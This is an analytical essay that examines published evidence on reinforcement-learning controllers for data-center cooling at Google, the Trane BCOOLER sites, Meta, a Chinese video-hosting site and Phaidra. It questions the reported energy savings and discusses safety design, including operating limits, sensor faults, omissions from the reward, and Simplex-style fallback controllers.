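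A 15% saving in total electricity is more plausible for less efficient operators. Jadhav and Liu put cooling at 30% to 40% of a data center's electricity, and cutting that by 40% would save 12% to 16% of the total. Google had much less to gain because it had already removed most of its overhead.

### The 2018 figure

Gamble and Gao measured the direct controller in kW/ton, which accounts for how much heat the plant removes, so a busier data center doesn't automatically look worse. The measure doesn't account for the weather or for how a plant's efficiency changes with its load.

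Dividing a kW/ton figure by 3.5 gives the amount that cooling adds to the PUE. In the example above, cooling adds 0.045 to the PUE, or about 0.16 kW/ton. A 30% improvement would bring it to 0.11 kW/ton and lower the PUE by about 0.014, saving about 1.2% of the building's energy.

Gamble and Gao measure the 30% saving against "the historical baseline before AI control", which could mean two things. If the baseline comes from before 2016, the 30% includes whatever the recommendation system had already saved. If it comes from the period when operators entered recommendations by hand, the 30% is on top of the earlier saving. A site that had saved 40% in 2016 would then have cut its cooling energy by 58% in total, since 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The first meaning seems more likely, because a further 30% cut on top of the earlier saving would have made a better headline than 30% alone.

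If the first meaning is right, the direct controller saved less than the 40% reported for its predecessor. That would not be surprising, because the 40% came from one site and may have been a best case, while the 30% is an average over several sites. Google had also narrowed the controller's operating range for safety, which may have reduced its savings.

### Did the controller improve with practice?

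Gamble and Gao say that the saving grew from 12% to about 30% because such systems improve with more data. Their graph shows both the saving and the number of training examples rising from September 2017 to July 2018. This doesn't establish that more data caused the larger saving, because other changes over those ten months could also have contributed. The label on the savings line, "Trailing twelve-month AI performance", raises a further problem.

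A trailing twelve-month figure is normally an average over the past year. In September 2017, when direct control had probably just begun, nearly all of that year would have belonged to the recommendation system. By July 2018, about ten of the twelve months would have belonged to the direct controller. Suppose that the recommendation system had been saving 12% and that the direct controller saved a constant 32% from its first day. The average in July would be:

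(2 × 12% + 10 × 32%) ÷ 12 ≈ 29%

In between, the line would climb steadily as each new month replaced an old one. This closely resembles the graph Google published, although the controller in this example learned nothing after its first day.

Google may have calculated the line differently, for example by averaging only the months since launch. The caption supports this because it links the 12% to the launch of autonomous control. Google has not published monthly figures, which would settle the question.

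If the line is a true twelve-month average, every point covers all four seasons, so the 30% can't come from comparing a cold winter with a hot summer.

### Google's fleet-wide PUE

Google publishes the average PUE of its large data centers every quarter. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives these averages over the previous twelve months:

| Period | Fleet PUE |
|---|---|
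| 2013 to third quarter of 2017 | 1.12 |
| Fourth quarter of 2017 to third quarter of 2019 | 1.11 |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 to end of 2023 | 1.10 (1.11 in one quarter) |
| 2024 | 1.09 to 1.10 |
| 2025 and first figures for 2026 | 1.09 |

If every site had saved what Evans and Gao reported, the fleet's PUE would have fallen from 1.12 to about 1.10. It reached 1.10 more than three years after their announcement. It didn't change for the first year, so the recommendation system was either running at few sites or saving much less than 40% at most of them. It first fell in the last quarter of 2017, just after direct control probably began.

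The timing is consistent with the controller having caused the drop, but the drop is only 0.01, the smallest change that two decimal places can show. The quarterly figures vary by more than that within a year. In 2018, they rose from 1.10 in winter to 1.13 in summer, then returned to 1.10.

The fleet also grew, from 13 campuses listed in mid-2016 to 35 in Google's first figures for 2026. A new campus often starts with a high PUE because few of its servers are running yet. The one at Eemshaven in the Netherlands reported 1.22 in its first quarter and 1.10 in the next. Others have been efficient from the start, and the one in Lancaster, Ohio, has stayed at 1.04. According to S&P Global (2026), the electricity use of Google's data centers more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, to 42 terawatt-hours a year. Much of the current average therefore comes from equipment that didn't exist when Google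 announced the controller.

Other changes can affect PUE at least as much as better settings do. New cooling equipment at two of Google's sites lowered their quarterly PUE from 1.22 and 1.19 to 1.14 in early 2012, before the company used any neural networks for cooling. Using more water on site can also lower PUE, according to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, because evaporation does some of the cooling that would otherwise take electricity. In 2013, Google widened its definition of overhead to include substations, water treatment and staff gyms, and recalculated that year's figures.

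The figures for individual campuses are no clearer. Between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018, the twelve-month PUE fell at seven of the 13 campuses and rose or stayed the same at the other six. In Iowa, where Gao watched operators try settings they doubted, PUE fell from 1.11 to 1.09 at one Google facility and rose from 1.10 to 1.12 at the other. Google has not said which sites used the controller, so outsiders can't compare sites with and without it.

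### The trials at the Trane sites

Luo and colleagues ran the best-documented test of this kind of controller. At each of the two sites, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Switching daily gave both controllers similar weather and, because a week has an odd number of days, a fair share of each weekday.

The team excluded the two hours after each switch between controllers. Over three months of alternating days, each controller therefore had about 45 days of 22 hours, or roughly 1,000 hours of data per site.

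Two days in a row can still differ in weather or occupancy, so the team sorted the remaining hours into groups by outdoor temperature and cooling load and compared the controllers only within each group. They then averaged the differences, giving more weight to the conditions in which the plant spent more time.

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers and only two groups:

| Conditions | Hours | Rules | BCOOLER | Saving |
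|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather, light load | 600 | 200 kW | 170 kW | 15% |
| Hot weather, heavy load | 400 | 500 kW | 475 kW | 5% |

The average saving is 11% when weighted by time but 8.75% when weighted by energy. Over all 1,000 hours, the rules would have used 320,000 kWh and BCOOLER 292,000 kWh. The energy-weighted figure is lower because the larger percentage saving applies to the hours when the plant uses less power.

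The real results had the same pattern. BCOOLER saved a larger percentage of energy in cool weather and at low load than in hot weather and at high load, though even then it used less energy than the rules. The paper doesn't make it quite clear whether the team averaged these percentages. If it did, the reported 9% and 13% are probably somewhat higher than the share of energy the plants saved over the trials.

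Luo and colleagues suggest that a plant has little room for improvement when its machines are running close to full capacity. On the hottest days the plant may need every tower and chiller, whichever controller runs it.

The trials ran while the weather was changing from warm to cool or from cool to warm. The chart of savings by temperature and load covers one site from 19 July to 1 November 2021. Luo and colleagues argue that this variety of weather makes it more likely that the savings would last all year. But the trials didn't cover a whole summer or winter, and the results suggest that a site with long, hot summers would save less.

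#### A strong baseline

The engineers tuned the rule-based controller before the trials, while they were preparing the buildings for BCOOLER, which made it harder for BCOOLER to beat. Luo and colleagues conclude that BCOOLER would probably save more at an average plant, where nobody has done this tuning.

A simulation by Jadhav and Liu shows how much the baseline matters. They modeled the cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where the pumps ran at one fixed speed in winter and a higher one in summer. On average, the pumps moved 2.9 times as much water as the machine needed to stay within its temperature limits. Adjusting the flow alone, without a neural network, saved 20% of the energy in the simulation. A large percentage saving can therefore be due as much to inefficient old controls as to better new ones, and Google has published little about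 the rules its controller replaced.

The percentages also apply to very different amounts of energy. In the example of a Google site at 0.16 kW/ton, a 40% cut saves about 0.06 kW per ton of cooling. If the Trane plants used 0.6 kW/ton, a good level according to the US Energy Department guide, savings of 9% to 13% would come to 0.05 to 0.08 kW per ton. On these assumptions, BCOOLER saved about as much electricity per ton as Google's system did, although its percentage savings were a third as large or less.

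#### What the trials could not separate

Luo and colleagues plotted BCOOLER's cumulative saving at one of the sites, meaning its average saving since the trial began. The line rose, apart from a flat stretch in August when they paused the experiment. A constant saving would have produced a flat line, so the later days must have saved more than the earlier ones. This makes the plot better evidence of improvement than Google's trailing average.

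They offer three possible reasons: the networks had more data, the team fixed software faults during the trial, and autumn weather left more room for savings. Only the first involves learning by the controller. The third probably mattered, because BCOOLER did better in cool weather throughout.

Luo and colleagues don't give a margin of error for the 9% or the 13%. The trials also weren't independent, because the researchers who ran them worked for the companies that had built BCOOLER and the rules. But they were much better controlled than anything Google has published about its own data centers, and they are the best available guide to what this method can save on a well-run chiller plant.

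### Where the savings came from

#### Spreading the load

Operators learned from the recommendation system to spread the cooling load over more machines, which saves power mainly in the fans and pumps. A fan's power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so n fans sharing a fixed airflow together draw power proportional to 1/n². Three fans therefore draw (2/3)² = 44% of the power that two would.

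The saving disappears if the machines don't slow down. In Gao's 2014 model, running more pumps at the same speed raised the PUE because each extra pump added its own power. Gao also noted that cooling towers can share the heat only if they all feed one common pipe, rather than each having its own.

This strategy was already known in 2016. Gao had described the effect for cooling towers two years earlier and explained it with the standard fan laws. The software's contribution was to apply the strategy more widely, or to lead operators to do so.

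#### Colder water in winter

Dan Fuenffinger, the Google operator, said the direct controller made colder water in winter, which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the data center. He didn't explain how the colder water did this.

The likely explanation is that colder water carries away more heat per gallon. If water reaches the air handlers at 55°F instead of 60°F, and leaves at 70°F either way, each gallon absorbs 50% more heat, so the pumps need to move only two-thirds as much water. By the cube rule, their power could fall by as much as 70%. Real pumps would save less because they have to maintain a minimum pressure. In winter the towers can supply the colder water with little extra fan power, since the outdoor air does most of the cooling.

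This seems to contradict Gao's 2014 test, in which warmer water saved energy when the towers worked alone, but both can be true. Colder water saves pump power but takes more fan power to produce, and which effect is larger depends on how cold the air is and how the site is built. Fixed rules are poorly suited to finding the balance hour by hour. But Google has published no measurements of the winter strategy, so how much it contributed to the 30% is unknown.

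#### Balancing towers and chillers

BCOOLER saved energy by running the cooling towers harder so that the chillers could work less, whereas the old rules kept the condenser water at one fixed temperature. It also saved energy by correcting for chiller sensors that had drifted, but a technician could have saved the same energy under the old rules by recalibrating them. Some of a learned controller's savings therefore come from making up for neglected maintenance, and a well-maintained plant would gain less from it.

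Luo and colleagues identified these strategies by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rules. They didn't measure how much of the 9% or 13% came from each strategy.

### Checks from outside

Everyone who has reported a saving at Google's data centers worked for Google or DeepMind. Neither the 40% nor the 30% figure comes from a peer-reviewed study, and Google has not released the data. The peer-reviewed server-floor experiment by Lazic and colleagues cut cooling costs by 6% to 9%, but it tested a different controller on different equipment.

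Jadhav and Liu are right that the 40% claim lacks peer review, but they wrongly attribute this criticism to Lazic and colleagues, whose paper never discusses the figure. That paper's only reference for DeepMind's work is Gao's 2014 white paper, and it doesn't cite the post by Evans and Gao. The criticism would have carried weight coming from Lazic and colleagues, because they worked for Google and would have been disputing their own company's result.

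## Who has taken the method further since 2018?

Google has published very little about its cooling controller since 2018. Its *2023 Environmental Report* lists smart temperature controls as an efficiency measure, alongside evaporative cooling and better power distribution, but that phrase could describe a neural network or an ordinary thermostat. On its current data-center page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google credits custom-built hardware and more efficient AI models but doesn't mention learned control of cooling. The latest first-hand evidence that the controller was still running is from 2022, when Luo and colleagues compared BCOOLER with the algorithm that cools Google's data centers. Google may still use it, since companies have little reason to announce that an old system still works.

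The 2016 figures have kept circulating. Data Centre Magazine wrote in January 2026 that Google had deployed the networks across its global fleet, cutting cooling energy by 40% and improving overall PUE by 15%. The 40% came from one unnamed site, and the 15% applied only to PUE overhead. A 15% cut in overall PUE would take a site from 1.12 to 0.95, below the minimum possible value of 1.0.

Google's fleet had a PUE of 1.09 in 2025, against an average of 1.54 in an industry survey that Google cites. All the overhead was therefore about 8% of the fleet's electricity, so even a perfect controller could save no more than that. The company's electricity use, water use and emissions all reached records that year as it built more AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

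The Trane trials also have no clear follow-up. Luo and colleagues presented them as live experiments whose difficulties could help other researchers, and announced no product. It is unclear whether Trane has since sold BCOOLER.

Other groups have built learned controllers for data centers, but few have tried them on real equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) covers 28 studies of control, some of which dealt with scheduling computing work instead of cooling. Eighteen used only simulations, and five reached physical hardware or a production site. These counts are approximate because the reviewers classified papers from their abstracts, and no second person checked the results. They also searched databases of research papers, which would miss a controller described only on a company's engineering blog, as Meta's is.

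### Meta's simulator

Most of Meta's data centers cool their servers with outdoor air. The air enters on an upper floor, where server exhaust can warm it or a fine mist can cool and humidify it. Fans then push it down to the servers. Meta's controller sets only the airflow that the fans should supply, while other control loops keep the air between 65°F and 85°F and within a range of humidity.

Meta (2022) decided against experimenting on live buildings because a single miscalculation could cause problems as serious as a loss of power. It built a simulator that uses the physics of a building to calculate temperatures, pressures and energy use from the weather, the server load and the settings. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes how the company trained a policy network with it:

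1. The software takes a real moment from a building's records.
2. It tries different airflows in the simulator and calculates the reward for each.
3. It keeps the airflows with the best rewards and trains the network to choose them.

Suppose the simulator tests 90%, 95% and 100% of the usual airflow for one recorded moment. If hot air leaks back into the cold aisle at 90% but not at 95%, the network learns to choose 95% in similar conditions.

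Training in a simulator avoids the problem that hurt BCOOLER's early networks, which learned from records in which the settings hardly changed. A simulator can run settings that a plant has never used, and Meta can prepare a controller for a new building that has no records yet. But the network also learns any mistakes in the simulator.

Since 2021 the network has directly set the airflow at one of Meta's data center regions. Meta reports that, on average, the supply fans used 20% less energy and the site used 4% less water. By the cube rule, a 20% cut in fan power needs only about 7% less air. Moving less air also reduces misting in hot or dry weather, which explains the water saving. None of the 28 studies that Ullah and colleagues reviewed accounted for water.

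Meta says that temperatures stayed within its limits, but it doesn't explain how it measured the savings. It plots the network's airflow against the airflow that the old control system would have set, and says that the difference converts easily into energy. The 20% figure may therefore be calculated rather than metered. Meta also doesn't say what would take over if the network failed. In 2024 it was extending the controller to its other existing data centers and planned to use the same method in its new ones for AI.

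### Learning only from records

The best-documented test in a working data center since 2018 took place in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues ran a controller for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms that host a video-sharing website (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Like Lazic and colleagues at Google, they controlled the fans and water valves of the air handlers but not the chiller plant. Each room had ten or eleven air handlers, each normally run by its own PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. A PID controller corrects a reading according to how far it is from its target, how long it has been off and how fast it is changing.

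In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns from existing records without experimenting. Zhan and colleagues had 20 months of records (about 180,000 samples) for one room and 15 months (about 140,000 samples) for the other. They considered it nearly impossible to train a controller on a working data center, although Lazic and colleagues had done so on a Google server floor.

Records from the old controllers covered a narrow range of settings, so the team built some knowledge of the room into its model. The network links each sensor to its neighbors and to the air handlers that affect it. It also has one part, f, that predicts how the room will change over the next step, and another, g, that starts from the later state and predicts the same change in reverse. Training penalizes the network when the two don't cancel out:

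penalty = ( f(current state) + g(later state) )²

If f predicts that an aisle will warm by 0.4°C, g should give −0.4°C. If g gives −0.1°C instead, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. The real calculation uses the network's internal description of the room, not temperatures. This check doesn't need a measured result, so the team could also apply it to settings that the records didn't contain. In a test room with 22 servers, the controller saved less energy without the check.

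#### Temperature limits inside the reward

BCOOLER discarded any setting that it predicted would break a limit. Zhan and colleagues put the temperature limits into the reward, where they compete with energy. The reward falls with the cube of each fan's speed, with the opening of each valve, and with a penalty for each temperature sensor:

temperature penalty = ln( 1 + e^(temperature − limit) )

With temperatures in °C, this penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The controller therefore starts to lose reward before an aisle reaches the limit, but a large enough saving in fan power could in principle outweigh the penalty for exceeding it.

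BCOOLER's team had avoided this approach because the weights were hard to choose. Zhan and colleagues chose weights that made each term about the same size on average in the records. When they multiplied the temperature weight by 5 and by 10 in the test room, the controller stayed within the limit and used about as much energy as before. Other learned controllers did worse in that room. Two of them, which Zhan and colleagues describe as aggressive, saved energy by letting the cold aisle get too warm.

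A policy network chooses all the fan and valve settings at once. Its training favors settings with a high predicted reward and penalizes those that differ much from the recorded ones. The training uses temporal-difference learning with a discount factor of 0.99, so the network accounts for effects several hours ahead, which BCOOLER could not do.

#### The trial

At first the data center's operator let the team control only four air handlers in each room, while the PID controllers ran the others. The team later controlled six, then all of them. The software averaged each new command with the previous four, so one bad command could move a fan only a fifth of the way to the commanded speed. The cold aisles stayed below their limit of 25°C throughout. The software wrote its commands directly to the air handlers, and Zhan and colleagues don't describe any automatic return to the PID controllers.

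The team measured the electricity that the air handlers used as a percentage of the electricity that the servers used:

| Air handlers under learned control | When | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two days in May | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
| Four | Three days in May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| Six | Six days in September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | One day in November (A), two days from late October (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

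The reported savings range from 14% to 21%. The 21% compares a single day in November with parts of two days in May, so the season may account for some of it. A longer test in Room B is more convincing. The learned controller ran four air handlers for 14 days and used less energy at every level of server load than PID control did over the next 14 days.

The percentages also cover only the air handlers, although Zhan and colleagues describe them as savings in the data center's cooling system. When the learned controller ran every unit, it saved about 0.9 kWh per 100 kWh of computing in Room A and 1.2 kWh in Room B. It tended to slow the fans and open the water valves a little wider, which could make the chilled-water pumps work harder. The team found no noticeable change in the pumps' speed or the water temperature after the controller took over, but two rooms may be too small a part of a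 large data center for a change to show.

The trial was peer-reviewed but not independent. Global Data Solutions, a company that helped fund the work, also supplied four of the paper's authors.

### Jim Gao's company

Gao left Google and founded Phaidra in 2019 with Vedavyas Panneershelvam, a former AlphaGo engineer, and Katie Hoffman, a specialist in industrial controls. The 40% saving at Google came from the 2016 recommendation system, which had operators in the loop. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* presents that saving as proof that AI could safely optimize complex physical infrastructure, but it isn't evidence that the software was safe to run on its own.

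Phaidra first sold to factories as well as data centers. In 2022 it claimed several Fortune 100 customers in fields from pharmaceuticals to paper but declined to name them, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Alums From Google's DeepMind Want to Bring AI Energy Controls*. Phaidra's *News & announcements* lists a 2024 agreement with ST Telemedia Global Data Centres to deploy the software in Singapore, and a 2026 pilot in the United Arab Emirates with Khazna Data Centers and the energy ministry. Neither entry includes measured savings. Phaidra raised more than $50 million in 2025 from investors that included the chipmaker NVIDIA.

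### Faster heat in AI servers

Phaidra's recent work deals with loads that change much faster than those Google's 2018 controller handled. The load in Google's data centers was fairly stable, and a decision every five minutes was enough. When a company trains a large AI model, thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work in step, and their power draw can jump from idle to maximum within seconds.

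Many of these servers use liquid cooling, because liquid removes heat better than air. Coolant distribution units, or CDUs, pump liquid through the server cabinets in a closed loop and pass its heat to the building's water. At the Frontier supercomputer, 25 CDUs serve 74 cabinets, according to Jadhav and Liu.

The coolant warms slowly, so a PID controller that responds to changes in its temperature acts three to five minutes late, according to Phaidra (2026). By then, the GPUs may be hot enough to slow down. Operators prevent this by keeping the coolant colder than it usually needs to be, which wastes energy.

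Phaidra's controller monitors the racks' electric power, which rises before the coolant temperature does, and sends the CDU a new setpoint when the power jumps. This is feed-forward control, which doesn't require a neural network. Phaidra's contribution is to use reinforcement learning to choose the setpoints.

Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX blueprint* (2025) says that the company trained the controller in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of one NVIDIA computing cluster. Phaidra then tested the controller on NVIDIA's production servers, where it improved further after several hours of learning from the live equipment. The method combines Meta's use of simulation with BCOOLER's learning on working machinery.

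In March 2026, Phaidra reported tests of its controller on an NVIDIA cluster training language models and on servers at CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs. The controller responded in less than ten seconds and cut overshoot, the amount by which the coolant temperature rises past its target, by 75% to 80% compared with well-tuned PID control. Phaidra said it and CoreWeave were extending the controller across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled fleet. Applied Digital, which operates large AI campuses, was also a partner.

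These are company claims, and no independent measurements are public. NVIDIA, Phaidra's partner in the tests, is also an investor in the company. It is also unclear how much the learning itself contributed, because the PID controllers apparently reacted only to the coolant, while Phaidra's controller also used the racks' power readings. A simple formula using the same readings might have removed much of the overshoot, but Phaidra reports no test of one.

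Phaidra doesn't say in either account what limits apply to the controller's setpoints or what takes over if it fails. Some precautions used in slower systems would not work here. Zhan and colleagues averaged each command with the previous four, at five-minute intervals, which would delay the full response to a heat spike by 20 minutes. An operator also has little chance to step in when the controller acts within ten seconds.

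Equipment can also limit how quickly cooling responds. In Jadhav and Liu's simulation of Frontier, adjusting both the flow and the temperature of the water saved 30.1% of the cooling system's energy. Limiting how quickly the equipment could change reduced the saving only to 27.8%. But the simulation used readings taken ten minutes apart, which can't show what happens when the heat changes within seconds.

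### From saving energy to gaining power

Steadier temperatures let an operator run the coolant warmer. Suppose the GPUs slow down when the coolant passes 45°C and the PID controller overshoots by 4°C. Then the target can't be higher than 41°C. If a better controller cuts the overshoot to 1°C, the target can rise to 44°C, and the chillers have less work to do.

The operator can then use the power that the chillers no longer need to run more GPUs. Consider a site with a 100 MW power supply whose PUE falls from 1.20 to 1.15:

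- At 1.20, the servers can draw 100 ÷ 1.20 = 83.3 MW.
- At 1.15, they can draw 100 ÷ 1.15 = 87.0 MW.

The site gains 3.6 MW of computing but still draws 100 MW. Ullah and colleagues define the net saving as the energy saved at a fixed amount of computing, minus the energy used by any extra computing the improvement allows. Here, the better cooling saves about 4.2 MW with the original servers, but the added servers and their cooling use all of it, so the net saving is zero.

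Phaidra makes this trade its main selling point. In a 2025 post, the company estimates that a one-gigawatt site has a revenue opportunity of $200 billion, so each 1% of inefficiency would cost $2 billion. Although this is a sales estimate, it shows why AI companies might buy a cooling controller even if their electricity bills don't fall.

### Prism, the assistant

Phaidra also sells Prism, an assistant built on a large language model, which it launched in March 2026 (Phaidra, 2026). Technicians ask Prism questions about their equipment, and it helps them analyze conditions and find faults, but it doesn't control the cooling. The conference organizer AI Engineer lists it separately from Phaidra Factory, the agents that monitor and optimize equipment.

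Phaidra announced a partnership with Aligned Data Centers in September 2026, and Aligned is deploying Prism. Prism's answers go to technicians, who can check them before acting, so the announcement isn't evidence that Aligned has let a learned controller run its cooling. Wrong answers are a practical concern for Phaidra, and two of its engineers titled their 2026 conference talk "Semantic Blindness: 500,000 Sensors Confused an LLM".

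## What does the design show about trusting an optimizer with machinery?

Google and the BCOOLER team trusted their controllers with machinery mainly because engineers limited the settings and the older rules could take over from the networks. Neither team claims to know why a network rates one setting above another. BCOOLER's team tested how the predictions changed with the settings, but nobody had to explain how the network produced them.

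BCOOLER's limits on the settings held whatever the networks had learned, but its limits on sensor readings relied on the networks' predictions. When an early network's predictions didn't take the settings into account, the software could still keep every chiller's setpoint between 40°F and 52°F, but the network's water-temperature forecasts were useless for choosing among settings. Only monitoring real readings and returning to the rules could then protect the water temperature.

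Automation also changed the operators' job. In 2016 they judged each recommendation, whereas under direct control, Gamble and Gao write, they keep control of "the operating boundaries". A wrongly approved setting lasts until the next recommendation, but the controller can use the gap left by a forgotten limit in any of its 288 decisions a day. Managers at the Trane sites found that setting limits is also harder than judging recommendations.

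### The conditions that made this workable

The controllers had few settings to adjust, so engineers could write limits for each one. They also had to consider combinations of settings, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of settings. BCOOLER's twelve settings form 66 pairs, and 24 settings would form 276. Even with twelve, the first list of limits contained contradictions. Much of this work has to be repeated at each building, and Luo and colleagues name reducing it as future research.

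BCOOLER's 15-minute window kept it from planning further ahead, but it also left out harm that appears later, such as a shortage of cooling 90 minutes after a chiller stops. A short window is a safeguard only if something else makes the decisions with delayed effects, as the hand-written rules did for the chillers.

A chiller plant also responds slowly enough for a controller to correct a poor choice. Suppose a plant holds 20,000 gallons of chilled water and serves a load of 500 tons. Warming the water by 1°F takes about 167,000 BTU (a BTU is the heat that warms a pound of water by 1°F), and the load adds 100,000 BTU a minute. If a bad setting leaves the plant 10% short of cooling, the water warms by 2°F in about 33 minutes, which gives a controller that acts every five minutes six chances to correct the setting. If every chiller stops, the same warming takes just over three minutes, less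 than one cycle. The controller can recover from its own mistakes, but a failed machine needs a faster response from the equipment on site. With AI servers, whose heat can jump within seconds, the controller loses most of the time it would have to correct a mistake.

BCOOLER's reward was based on measured electricity use, and none of its settings could change how the meters measured it. The controller could therefore increase its reward only by making the plant draw less power.

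Finally, each plant already had a working rule-based controller to return to. BCOOLER saved 9% and 13% of the energy used at the two plants, so going back to the rules raised energy use by about 10% and 15%. For a plant drawing 400 kW under BCOOLER, a needless day under the rules would waste roughly 1,000 to 1,400 kWh, or $100 to $140 at 10 cents per kWh. That is low enough for an operator to switch BCOOLER off over a vague doubt.

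Switching back to the old controller becomes harder once a site depends on the savings. A site with a 100 MW supply might lower its PUE from 1.20 to 1.15 and use the spare power to run more servers. If the old controller then takes over and the PUE goes back to 1.20, the site needs 104 MW. The operator has to shut down or slow some servers, which gives them a reason to keep the learned controller running despite doubts about it.

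### The sensor that defines the limit

The design also depends on accurate sensors. For example, the chillers' sensors read 2°F higher than the shared sensor that defined the 45°F limit, so BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F. Luo and colleagues describe this correction as an improvement.

Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to miscalibration and take the shared sensor as the standard. They also report that a recalibration of the chillers' sensors once made the readings jump, which supports the idea that those sensors drifted. But a gap between two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong. Even two accurate sensors may differ a little, as Luo and colleagues point out, because they measure the water in slightly different places. The same readings would appear if the chillers' sensors were right and the shared sensor read 2°F too low:

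| Fault | Real water temperature, chillers set to 45°F | Real water temperature, chillers set to 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers' sensors read 2°F too high | 43°F | 45°F |
| Shared sensor reads 2°F too low | 45°F | 47°F |

With the chillers set to 47°F, the shared sensor reads 45°F in both rows. A fixed rule that set the chillers to 45°F would keep the water within its limit whichever sensor was at fault, but would waste power if the chillers' sensors were wrong. Setting them to 47°F, as BCOOLER does, saves that power but breaks the limit if the shared sensor is wrong.

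If the controller's thermometer gave a wrong reading, no check that relied on the same thermometer would detect the error. Google's second layer of verification would help only if it used a different one, and Gamble and Gao don't say whether it did.

Slow drift would be harder still to spot. If the shared sensor's reading fell by half a degree a month relative to the true temperature, the controller would keep raising the chillers' setpoints to hold the reading at 45°F. After four months the water would be 2°F too warm, with no recorded violation. The drift would look like a success, because warmer water takes less compressor power.

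Repairing a sensor can also cause trouble. If a technician corrected the chillers' sensors overnight, a setpoint of 47°F would produce water at 47°F the next morning, but networks trained on the old readings might still predict 45°F. This time the shared sensor would reveal the error, and the plant could return to rule-based control, so a repair that improved the plant might also disable the networks' control of it.

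A third thermometer would identify the faulty sensor in either case. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies from seven countries, recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses. Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The BCOOLER sites allowed a partial check without a third thermometer. When only one chiller ran, its outlet and the shared pipe carried the same water, so the team could plot the two readings against each other and see when they diverged.

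### What the reward leaves out

BCOOLER's reward measured only electricity use. An optimizer gives no weight to anything missing from its reward, and setting a limit on such a thing keeps the optimizer from crossing that limit but not from going right up to it.

The margin below the temperature limit is an example. With the chillers set to 45°F, the shared sensor would have read 43°F. Nobody had planned that two-degree margin, but in the 500-ton example it would give operators about three minutes if every chiller stopped. BCOOLER used the margin to save energy, since it was trying to bring the water as close to 45°F as it could. Operators who want a reserve like this have to write it into the limit, because an optimizer will use up any slack if doing so saves energy.

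Water is a larger omission, since a site can often save electricity by evaporating more of it. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026) write in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* that evaporative cooling can cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% in some climates. A data center of several hundred megawatts may then use millions of gallons of water a day. They also cite Google, which told the European Commission in 2026 that evaporation can lower a site's peak PUE from 1.35 to 1.10 in a Central European climate. A controller that minimizes only energy would use the extra water even in a drought.

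Nobody has shown that Google's controller or BCOOLER used more water. Gamble and Gao don't report water use, and neither do Luo and colleagues. BCOOLER could have raised or lowered it, because towers that work harder to cool the water may evaporate more of it, but chillers that draw less power also leave less heat to remove. Meta's fan controller reduced both electricity and water use, so saving electricity doesn't always require more water.

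Ren and colleagues put water into the quantity that a controller minimizes. Their design for an AI data center, which they tested only in simulation, adds up three costs over time:

cost = sum of ( λ_w × water used + λ_b × battery use + λ_p × penalty for slowing the servers )

Each λ is a weight, and the weight on water can change with local conditions. Suppose a setting saves 10 kWh an hour but evaporates another 40 gallons. At 10 cents per kWh and a water weight of 1 cent per gallon, the setting saves $1.00 and costs $0.40, so the controller should choose it. If a drought raises the weight to 3 cents, the water costs $1.20 and the controller should not choose it. Choosing the weights is the hard part. BCOOLER's team avoided such weights by using limits. A limit on water would be easy to write, such as a maximum number of gallons a day, but a controller with a 15-minute window would also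 need some way to spread that allowance over the day.

No source reports extra equipment wear, but wear builds up over a long period and the three-month trials were too short to rule it out. The two-hour limit on switching protected BCOOLER's chillers. Luo and colleagues mention no similar limit for pumps or towers, though they don't list all the limits. The controller could revise pump and tower settings every five minutes, while the old rules had left many settings unchanged. In Wong and colleagues' simulation, one algorithm switched chillers every five minutes to collect reward, which shows what can happen when the reward and the limits don't cover wear properly.

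### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers paired untrusted controllers with trusted ones long before Google automated its cooling. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha developed a version called the Simplex architecture. In this design, a complex controller runs the machine because it performs better, while a simple controller that engineers can verify stands by. A small amount of decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller when necessary.

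With this arrangement, nobody has to prove that the complex controller is correct. Engineers have to prove that the simple controller can bring the machine back to safety from every state that the decision logic allows. Those states form the recovery region, and the switch has to happen before the machine leaves it. For water that must not get too warm, a rough version of the rule is:

switching temperature = hard limit − fastest warming rate × (time between checks + time the simple controller needs)

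Suppose the water must never exceed 52°F and can warm by 0.2°F a minute. The software checks it every five minutes, and the rules take 15 minutes to bring another chiller into service. The water could warm by 4°F in those 20 minutes, so the logic has to switch to the rules at 48°F. If it switched at 49°F, the water could reach 53°F.

By contrast, the failovers in Google's system and BCOOLER took over after the controller had broken a limit. This works like Simplex only if the limits are well short of real danger. Limits on comfort or on the air entering a server probably are, but neither team has published how long its fallback rules take to recover a plant.

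The recovery time also depends on the state the learned controller leaves the machinery in. If it has just stopped a chiller that can't restart for two hours, the rules may need 120 minutes instead of 15. The formula then gives a switching temperature of 27°F, which is below freezing, so no workable one exists. Not letting the networks choose the number of chillers avoided a difficult forecast, and it therefore also kept them from making the decision most likely to leave the fallback without enough cooling.

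The rule-based controllers also fell short of what Simplex requires of its simple controller. Years of use had tested them only in the states they produced. A learned controller can hand over a plant in a state the rules would never have reached, with more towers running or a different water temperature. Simplex has the same weakness with sensors, since its decision logic can't react to an error it can't measure.

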